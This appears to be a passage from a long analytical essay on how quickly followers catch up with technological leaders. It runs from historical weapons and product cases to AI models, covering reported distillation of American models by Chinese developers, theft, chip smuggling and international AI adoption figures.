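| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in developing economies (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
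| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The internet reached the average country about 20 times as fast as the cotton spindle did, but developing economies made much less use of it relative to rich ones. The 135% for 4G is based on the number of people a network covers, many of whom may not own a 4G phone or be able to afford the data, so it may not be a real reversal of this pattern.

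The lag for solar power is long because it is measured from the first silicon cell in 1954, decades before solar electricity was cheap. The lag for AI would also be decades if measured from the first neural networks in the 1950s, but months if measured from ChatGPT.

These averages are a poor guide to how soon China will match an American model, because they cover every kind of country and count imports as adoption. They are more useful for countries that don't build frontier models. Fink and colleagues also found that differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in adoption lags as differences between countries. Technologies that resemble AI are therefore a better starting point for a forecast than the record of the country in question.

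### The argument that copying has become harder

The studies of products and adoption suggest that leads are getting shorter, but *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that leads in advanced weapons are getting longer because the weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

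According to Gilli and Gilli, a follower needs laboratories, test sites and experienced engineers before it can use a stolen design, and ordinary industry no longer provides them. They say it also needs knowledge spread among thousands of people, each of whom could pass on only a small part of it.

One of their two test cases is HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship Britain commissioned in 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. Germany still caught up within three to five years, because its civilian industries had skills it could transfer. For example, six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp stopped about as much as eight inches of a British rival's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies had similar hit rates, with 2.45% of British shells and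 2.3% of German shells hitting their targets.

The other case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China had much more help than Germany. INSS's *Buy, Build, or Steal* describes how China gained access to Western components from 1977, bought and co-produced Russian fighters after 1989, obtained Israeli technology, and used espionage. But Gilli and Gilli judged that China's stealth aircraft was still inferior to the F-22 about twenty years after the programme began.

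The dates support part of this argument. Germany's first dreadnought entered service about three years after Britain's, while China's J-20 took about 12 years to follow the F-22. The claim that the J-20 was still inferior is harder to check. British and German ships fought each other at Jutland, but the J-20 and the F-22 have never fought, and both governments keep their aircraft's performance secret.

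Two cases are also too few to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of the follower's starting point. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the 1990s was much poorer than the United States and was still building aircraft based on old Soviet designs. Wealth and general technical skill were evidently not enough for Japan when it developed its F-2 fighter with American help. The scholar Stephen Brooks, whom Gilli and Gilli quote, called the F-2 no better than the American F-16C and at least twice as expensive.

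Jet engines provide stronger evidence than complete aircraft. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* explains that the countries that make them have built up their expertise over decades. Cheung (2011) still considered Chinese aircraft engines well below world standards. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) wrote that China still faced a long and expensive process of trial and error before it could produce the most advanced weapons. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20, which first flew with Russian ones, so the lead lasted a long time but was not permanent.

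Leads in chipmaking equipment can last nearly two decades. ASML, a Dutch company, delivered its first experimental extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, in 2006. No other company had brought one to market by 2025, including Nikon and Canon of Japan, which had once led the market for older lithography machines.

### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley replied that comparing stealth with *Dreadnought* is unfair. The ship combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had also thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley considers precision-guided weapons a better modern equivalent of *Dreadnought*, and thinks China has mastered them more successfully than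 stealth.

Farley also argues that the spread of many weapons depends on which countries want them. Many industrial countries could build cruise missiles, ballistic missiles or even nuclear weapons, and treaties against the spread of these weapons suggest that technical difficulty is not enough to prevent it. Export controls can lengthen a lead, and legal arms sales that include shared production may transfer more know-how than spying does.

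In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argued that the United States still had no rival in stealth, even though others had long had access to the science behind it. A Soviet physicist, they wrote, had explained how to reduce radar reflections in a journal article in 1962. Russia and China had examined the wreck of an American F-117 aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and China had spied on the American stealth programmes since the 2000s.

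This is a good argument against the view that published science and espionage are enough to close a lead. It does not rebut Farley's point about choice, because a lead can also last when few other countries try to catch up. China did try, and it took 12 years to succeed.

### What separates short leads from long ones

Four features explain much of the difference, and AI models share some of them with each group.

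| Feature | Example of a short lead | Example of a long lead | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Atomic bomb: public from 1945 | Stealth aircraft: public from 1988 | Public on release, or earlier |
| Know-how that is hard to write down | Dreadnoughts: little | Jet engines: a great deal | Some, mainly in running large training projects |
| Specialised suppliers | Dreadnoughts: ordinary heavy industry | Lithography: a few firms with unique skills | A few makers of advanced chips and memory |
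| Capital cost | Dreadnoughts: high, but within reach of several powers | Stealth fighters: too high for most countries | Moderate to follow, very high to lead |

Knowing that a technology is possible saves a follower from spending years on something that might not work. But this knowledge isn't enough to make a lead short, since leads in stealth aircraft and good jet engines lasted a long time even though everyone knew both were possible. Followers in AI can also distill a released model by training their own model on its outputs, whereas a follower can't build a jet engine just by watching one run.

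Know-how can be so hard to record that even its owner loses it. When the United States needed more of a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it found that it had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli report that making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. They also quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors as saying that what cannot be written down "can hardly be stolen."

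An AI model is unusual because the finished product is a computer file, the model's weights, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable chips. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would match it at once, but would not necessarily know how to train the next one. That also takes experience with data, experiments and failures in large clusters. Some of this experience moves between companies when staff change jobs.

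Suppliers can hold back a follower even when it has all the information it needs. In the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to produce them. The Soviet Union solved the problem in the 1980s by buying machines from Japan's Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. Chinese AI developers depend on foreign chips and memory in a similar way, and they have also found ways around export controls.

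Capital matters more for staying at the frontier than for following it. DeepSeek's models show that a developer can have enough money to produce a good model but not enough for the research and computing needed to lead.

Unlike fighters, AI models also draw on ordinary commercial skills. A company needs much the same chips, software and engineers for a frontier model as for a chatbot, just as Krupp's steelmaking helped Germany build battleships. On most of these features, a model is closer to a dreadnought than to a stealth fighter, but it runs on chips that are among the hardest products in the world to copy. A lead in models should therefore stay short as long as followers can get enough chips. If they can't, the lead might slowly lengthen towards the much longer leads in chipmaking.

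### Leads that are missing from the record

Lists of how long famous technologies took to copy make leads look shorter than they usually are. People remember the atomic bomb and Sputnik partly because two superpowers were racing and the loser caught up. Technologies that only one country wanted, or that nobody managed to copy, rarely appear in these lists.

The median is a safer summary than the mean when some leads have not ended. The United States first landed a crew on the Moon in July 1969, and no other country has done so in the 57 years since. In the list of weapons and satellites, the five intervals between the first and second countries have a mean of 4.2 years. Adding the Moon landing at 57 years raises the mean to 13 years, which is still too low because that lead continues. The median rises only from 3.1 to 3.6 years.

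The business studies have a similar problem. If competitors imitated 60% of patented products within four years, 40% were still uncopied at that point. An average based only on copied products would leave out the longest leads. Some of the uncopied products may not have been worth copying, which is also true of some weapons.

The choice of cases can also make leads look too long. Gilli and Gilli picked one of the most complicated weapons ever built, and engines and lithography attract attention because few companies have mastered them. Thousands of ordinary components that China learned to make within a year or two would not appear in a study of American military superiority.

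The superpower cases most closely match the United States and China in resources and motivation, while the product studies are closer to how AI companies compete. Both suggest that a determined follower usually needs months or a few years to catch up. But these technologies had much slower development cycles than AI. A seven-month lag is short for a bomb or a battleship, but in AI the leader may release several better models in that time.

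## How rivals have matched AI results, and how quickly

AI developers have often produced something comparable to a rival's new result within months. The exact interval depends on what counts as comparable:

| First result | Comparable result | What counts as a match | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | A better model exists | 7 months |
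| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | A deliberate copy performs about as well | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), late 2020 | RoseTTAFold (an academic team), mid-2021 | Nearly as accurate | 7 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | First Chinese model to surpass it, May 2024 | Better overall | 14 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About level on METR's software tasks | 4 months |
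| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu), by September 2026 | Similar hacking ability, in Anthropic's view | under 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), July 2026 | Developers prefer its web-page code | 5 weeks |

Ben Cottier worked out the GPT-3 dates in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Epoch AI uses AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of fast copying. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled "Claude Mythos". If Anthropic meant Mythos 5, which came out in June, the gap between the two models is under four months.

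Rivals seem to be matching AI results faster. Researchers outside the big companies waited 23 months for a downloadable model as good as GPT-3, but only four months for one as good as o1-preview. By 2024 many more companies were training language models, and adding reasoning to an existing model cost little. Still, as with the atomic bomb and Sputnik, a list of famous results probably makes copying look faster than it usually is.

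### How the criterion changes the interval

Even for GPT-3 alone, estimates of how long rivals took to match it range from seven months to more than two years. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but it published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so the gap between publications was about 18 months. OpenAI had also delayed its own paper, by about four months in Cottier's estimate. Counting from when that paper could have been ready, DeepMind took 11 months.

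Cottier defines a replica much more strictly. It must have the same architecture as the original and benchmark scores within 2% of the original's. By that definition, the interval is 23 months. He also looked for a model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, he was 90% confident that none existed.

RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Biologists who needed only a protein's rough shape had a substitute within seven months, but those who needed AlphaFold 2's accuracy had to wait until DeepMind published its method, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

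The shortest claimed lag behind o1 comes from Epoch AI's essay, which cites word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt the reasoning method two weeks after OpenAI announced it. DeepSeek took four months to match o1-preview. On METR's tasks, DeepSeek had still not matched the full version of o1 almost six months after its release.

Estimates of how far recent Chinese models lag show the same spread. A 2026 forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 54 to 53 on the Artificial Analysis index about two months after Opus came out. On Epoch AI's index, K2.6 was about five months behind the frontier.

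The five-week figure for Kimi K3 uses the loosest criterion of all, its win in Arena's vote on web-page code, which Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also reported. One of the models it beat was GPT-5.6 Sol, which by scaling01's count had come out only seven days earlier. Seven days is too short to copy a model, so Moonshot must have started work on K3 long before that release. The time between two releases can therefore be much shorter than the time it takes to catch up. CyberScoop reported that Moonshot acknowledged K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 had not matched either model on that stricter criterion.

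### Publications and hints

A paper can give a rival a complete method, but even a vague description helps. RoseTTAFold's makers knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from protein sequences to a structure and roughly what kinds of component it used, but not its exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. This was enough to get within ten points of AlphaFold 2's score, with about half as much computing by Epoch AI's estimate.

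Developers can slow this route by publishing late or leaving out details. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method.

Most of the ideas behind GPT-3 were public, but Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle to matching it, followed by expertise. He estimates that a typical project to match it spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. He also thinks the core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of more than a billion parameters.

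Waiting did make the copy much cheaper:

| Estimated cost or size | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the older ones. OpenAI could buy newer chips too, so cheaper hardware helps a follower reach a level the leader reached earlier, but doesn't by itself narrow the gap between them.

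### Knowing that something works

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they seem not to have known how useful such a large model would be. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up work on similar models. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published, someone else would have made the same discovery in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

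Knowing that an AI result is possible helps rivals match it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that several athletes broke soon after the first one did. Rivals learn that a result is possible on the day it is announced, and a company can't keep that secret once it sells the product.

Information about how a model was built is of little use to anyone who lacks the means to act on it. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built a model comparable to GPT-3 on its own in the two years after GPT-3. Even well-equipped rivals need time to train their own model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

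### Staff who change jobs

Some of a developer's most valuable knowledge can be stated in a sentence. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls such knowledge "algorithmic secrets", which include model designs, the order of the training steps, practical tips and ideas for new research. Researchers who change employers often take this knowledge with them in their heads. Toner directs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

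A rival can gain knowledge that papers leave out as soon as it hires a researcher who has it, but the researcher can't bring the old employer's data, chips or colleagues. Researchers move towards the leaders as well as away from them. Some have left OpenAI for France's Mistral, while others leave universities for the richest companies.

No one has measured how much staff moves contribute to China's progress, but economists have studied the broader effect of rivals' research on a company. Epoch AI cites a finding that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for model quality, but such a small effect makes it hard to believe that leaked knowledge could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

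### Open weights and shared data

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can download the whole model the same day. The leading American models are closed, so China now gets relatively little from the United States this way. Published weights matter more for the spread of advances between Chinese companies.

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports conversations with people in the industry in Beijing in early 2026. They claimed that Moonshot and Zhipu had built Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on DeepSeek's open models. One said colleagues believed that months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

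AI Proem did not verify these claims, and the public documents fit them only partly. Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design, but it also did a great deal of training itself. It made K2.5 by training its own K2 model on about 15 trillion more tokens. An AI Proem reader asked why Kimi and GLM beat DeepSeek on benchmarks if their makers were just waiting for DeepSeek, and the obvious explanation is the training those makers did themselves.

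The same people described a trade in training data. A leading developer might pay about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples that the seller can't offer to anyone else for one or two months. Chinese companies could then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, some of their lag is the wait for the data to go on sale. Like open weights, the data would help a follower only with what others had already worked out.

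### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. Google researchers first described the method in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Today developers usually add a strong language model's written answers to the student's training data. American companies do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

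DeepSeek published a useful test of the method along with R1. It used about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
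| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters (671 billion in total). The smallest lost most of R1's ability in science. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. The same student scored 83.9% on MATH, an easier test, so MATH results alone would suggest that a tiny model can retain almost all of its teacher's ability.

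Distillation needs little data. The 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in a model's general training. It can also start quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese start-up MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### How much computing power distillation saves

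Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving on three pieces of evidence, none of which measures the saving directly. For the Qwen students, the saving in general training was several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH, which suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training and so contributed at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

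Anthropic tested distillation itself and reports significant gains in reasoning, programming and tool use in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), using fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. It also found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has an interest in showing that distillation is powerful.

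That second finding weakens the suggestion in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that K3 does poorly at hacking because of blocked answers. If general reasoning carries over to hacking, blocked answers should matter less, so K3's poor hacking results are weak evidence for or against distillation.

Toner points out that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can't "steal" a whole model. It speeds up or replaces some stages of training, and the developer has to do the rest. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. R1 learned much of its reasoning this way.

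A follower also can't distill a model it can't use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. Yet Anthropic considered GLM-5.3 a rival to Mythos in hacking, and AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Mythos 5. The two Chinese companies must have reached that level in other ways, perhaps partly by distilling other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected answers to hacking problems from another American company's best model before releasing GLM-5.3.

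### The accusations and the replies

People have suspected DeepSeek of distillation since 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw individuals they linked to the company extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first counts of requests to Claude that it attributed to Chinese developers, and it added more in September:

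| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | published February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | published February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | published February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
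| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

The counts show large-scale activity, but they don't measure how much the models improved. Some of the exchanges were not new training examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material it already had. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of those answers for training.

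If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, even 10 million exchanges would have given MiniMax roughly 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its Qwen students. If exchanges were a tenth as long, MiniMax would still have had more than twice what DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February count would come to only about 1.5 billion tokens, so they are a less likely explanation for its progress up to then.

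OpenAI made similar accusations. In February it told Congress that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distill frontier models, Caixin Global (2026) reports, and on 30 September it accused Moonshot of doing so on a wide scale. Google also reported attempts to copy Gemini but named no companies, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

The US government made the strongest accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said six Chinese companies had distilled American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's account of how little computing R1 had needed, because DeepSeek had allegedly used American models to create training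 data.

DeepSeek had already answered part of this charge. Scientific American reported in 2025 that the company told reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

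China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July, after American officials accused Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any.

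Some American companies defend distillation in general. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without permission. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds and Meta uses distillation openly, so they also have a stake in the issue. The letter doesn't address whether particular Chinese companies broke the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say the activity they detected breached their terms of service, but a specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

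### How much of Kimi K3 came from American models

On 22 July, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. He did not explain how the government knew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that month that K3 was made by distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

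Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that the timing made the accusation absurd. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Xian as joking that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Xian counted from 1 July, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3.

Even 37 days is very short for training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so Fable 5 can't have been the foundation of K3. It could still have contributed late in training, when developers add a teacher's answers. DeepSeek's student models needed only 800,000 examples. The agencies' September accusation, as Caixin Global summarises it, is also about these later stages. Xian's argument also doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

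Anthropic's September report offers little support for the claim about Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. In the Moonshot episode that Anthropic described in most detail, the vast majority of requests went to Claude Opus. The government may have other evidence, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check the claim.

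Nobody has published a measurement of how much of K3's ability came from American models. In *America First*, mtslive cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, but is unsure how confident Leech would be in it and calls the whole argument speculation.

Counting tokens doesn't settle how much Moonshot's models gained from American models' answers. If the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total 230 billion, about 1.5% of the 15 trillion tokens Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5. Some of the exchanges also came too late for K3. But a model learns much more from a worked solution to a hard problem than from an average web page, so 1.5% of the text could account for far more than 1.5% of the ability. Measuring this would require training the same model twice, with and without the American answers.

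Before K3, Toner judged that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow so closely. The technical evidence fits this judgment better than it fits the agencies' description of distillation as "core". There is a strong case that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but a much weaker one that they needed to do so to build good models.

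### Theft

Stealing a frontier model's weights would let a rival match that model at once, but would not let it build the model's successor. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to steal.

The cases she lists involved other secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

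Stolen methods can be useful within weeks, and stolen training data is useful as soon as the thief has a model to train, but stolen chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory to make the chips. None of the three cases shows that a Chinese developer's model improved because of the theft. Theft may still have had a significant effect, since a successful spy would leave no public record.

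### Restricted chips obtained abroad

Chips from abroad give a follower more computing power but no knowledge of the leader's methods. In July, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that month that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips, though an investigation doesn't establish that the accusation is true.

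The evidence is stronger for China as a whole than for Moonshot, since smuggled chips probably made up about a third of the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smuggling is slower than distillation because a company has to obtain, install and connect the machines before it can train anything. It also makes the other routes more useful. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so a developer with more of them can make better use of the answers it collects.

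### Copying in both directions

American developers also learn from Chinese ones. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the data a model stores about earlier text to save memory. It also developed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method behind R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The developer therefore doesn't need to train a second model to predict how good each answer will be.

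mtslive writes that several Chinese techniques have become central to the design of American models, but doesn't name them. Closed developers rarely disclose their methods, so outsiders can't tell how widely they use MLA or GRPO. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, without treating them as established.

Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer with little computing power to keep up, but only inventing better methods could put it ahead. A small developer has some reason to take risks, because a failed training run costs it less. But some inventions save more computing power the larger the model is, which favors developers that can train large models. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of computing power, developed the modern language model and the first reasoning models.

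Copying methods helps both sides. Suppose the leader has 10 units of effective compute and the follower has 1. If each learns enough from the other to double its efficiency, the leader has 20 units and the follower has 2, so the ratio is still ten to one. The lag stays the same because it depends on the ratio.

Copying may help the follower more than the leader, though, because the leader has already done things the follower can't yet do. If copying triples the follower's efficiency and raises the leader's by half, the ratio falls from ten to five. At the growth rate assumed earlier for effective compute, the lag falls from about 11 months to eight. Distillation is the most one-sided route, because a stronger model gains less from training on a weaker model's outputs. That is why Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how developers with little computing power could stay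 close.

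## Measuring a lead in use

A country can benefit from a foreign model without copying it, because most developers sell theirs abroad. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 37.1% of working-age South Koreans used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% of working-age Americans. Microsoft links an earlier jump in South Korean use to GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI that was much better in Korean than earlier models.

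A country's gains from AI depend on how many people and organisations use it and how much they adapt their work to it. A factory, for example, may need cleaner data, new machines and retrained staff before even the best model makes it more productive.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen to power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries can use. One of Ding's examples is the United States in the late 19th century. Germany led in chemistry, but American manufacturers spread new ways of making machinery across many industries, and the United States became the leading economic power.

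Ding uses the Soviet Union as a warning in the other direction. He recounts in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. One comparison of nine technology fields ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at spreading them through the economy. Western observers who looked at Soviet inventions expected the country to keep rising, but by the 1970s its productivity growth was slowing.

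Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, applied the same reasoning to China. He says China has a "diffusion deficit" because it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. On an international index of access to and use of information technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States. Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. Ding counted 29 universities in China able to train ordinary AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he also cites regulatory obstacles as a cause of the deficit.

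The university count is weak evidence. It includes any university that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. Such a paper suggests good research, but it doesn't show that the university trains engineers who can, for example, install a chatbot at an insurance company. The count also doesn't account for how many students each university teaches.

Much of Ding's evidence also predates the rush to use AI in China. Fortune (2026) describes crowds of ordinary people getting help to install an AI agent on their laptops, including a human resources manager worried about falling behind. Chinese developers also give away strong models, which makes adoption cheaper. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that this open strategy reinforces China's dominance in industry. Harvard's D3 institute summarises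 work suggesting that China's approach could produce faster and cheaper competitors, though that work also notes that AI deployment is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai.

A different objection is that AI may not behave like electricity. If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, the country with the best model could pull ahead before the technology has spread anywhere. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because no earlier general-purpose technology did the research that improved it. Ding (2023) also told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his argument was about long-term economic growth and applied less to other ways AI could affect national security.

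### How many people use AI

Surveys give very different answers about which country uses AI more, mainly because they count different things. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It starts from anonymous data from Windows computers and adjusts for other devices and for internet access. These are its figures for some of the countries it covers:

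| Country | Second half of 2025 | Early 2026 (Q1) | Spring 2026 (Q2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The spring figures come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and, for the United States, from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranks 21st. According to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, this is partly because people in rural counties use AI much less than people in cities, a problem Singapore doesn't have.

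China is not among Microsoft's top 25. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives an earlier Microsoft estimate, from 2025, of 15.4% for China and 26.3% for the United States. China has about 960 million people aged 15 to 64, so 15.4% would be roughly 150 million users. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a government body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, about three and a half times as many.

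Differences in method could explain a gap this large. CNNIC counts anyone who used a generative AI product at least once in the past six months, usually on a phone. Microsoft measures phone use only indirectly, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China. Microsoft's method also gives low numbers for the United States, but the difference there is smaller. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey put American use at 54.6% of working-age adults in late 2025, about twice Microsoft's figure. Microsoft therefore probably underestimates China's use relative to that of the United States, unless CNNIC's count is inflated.

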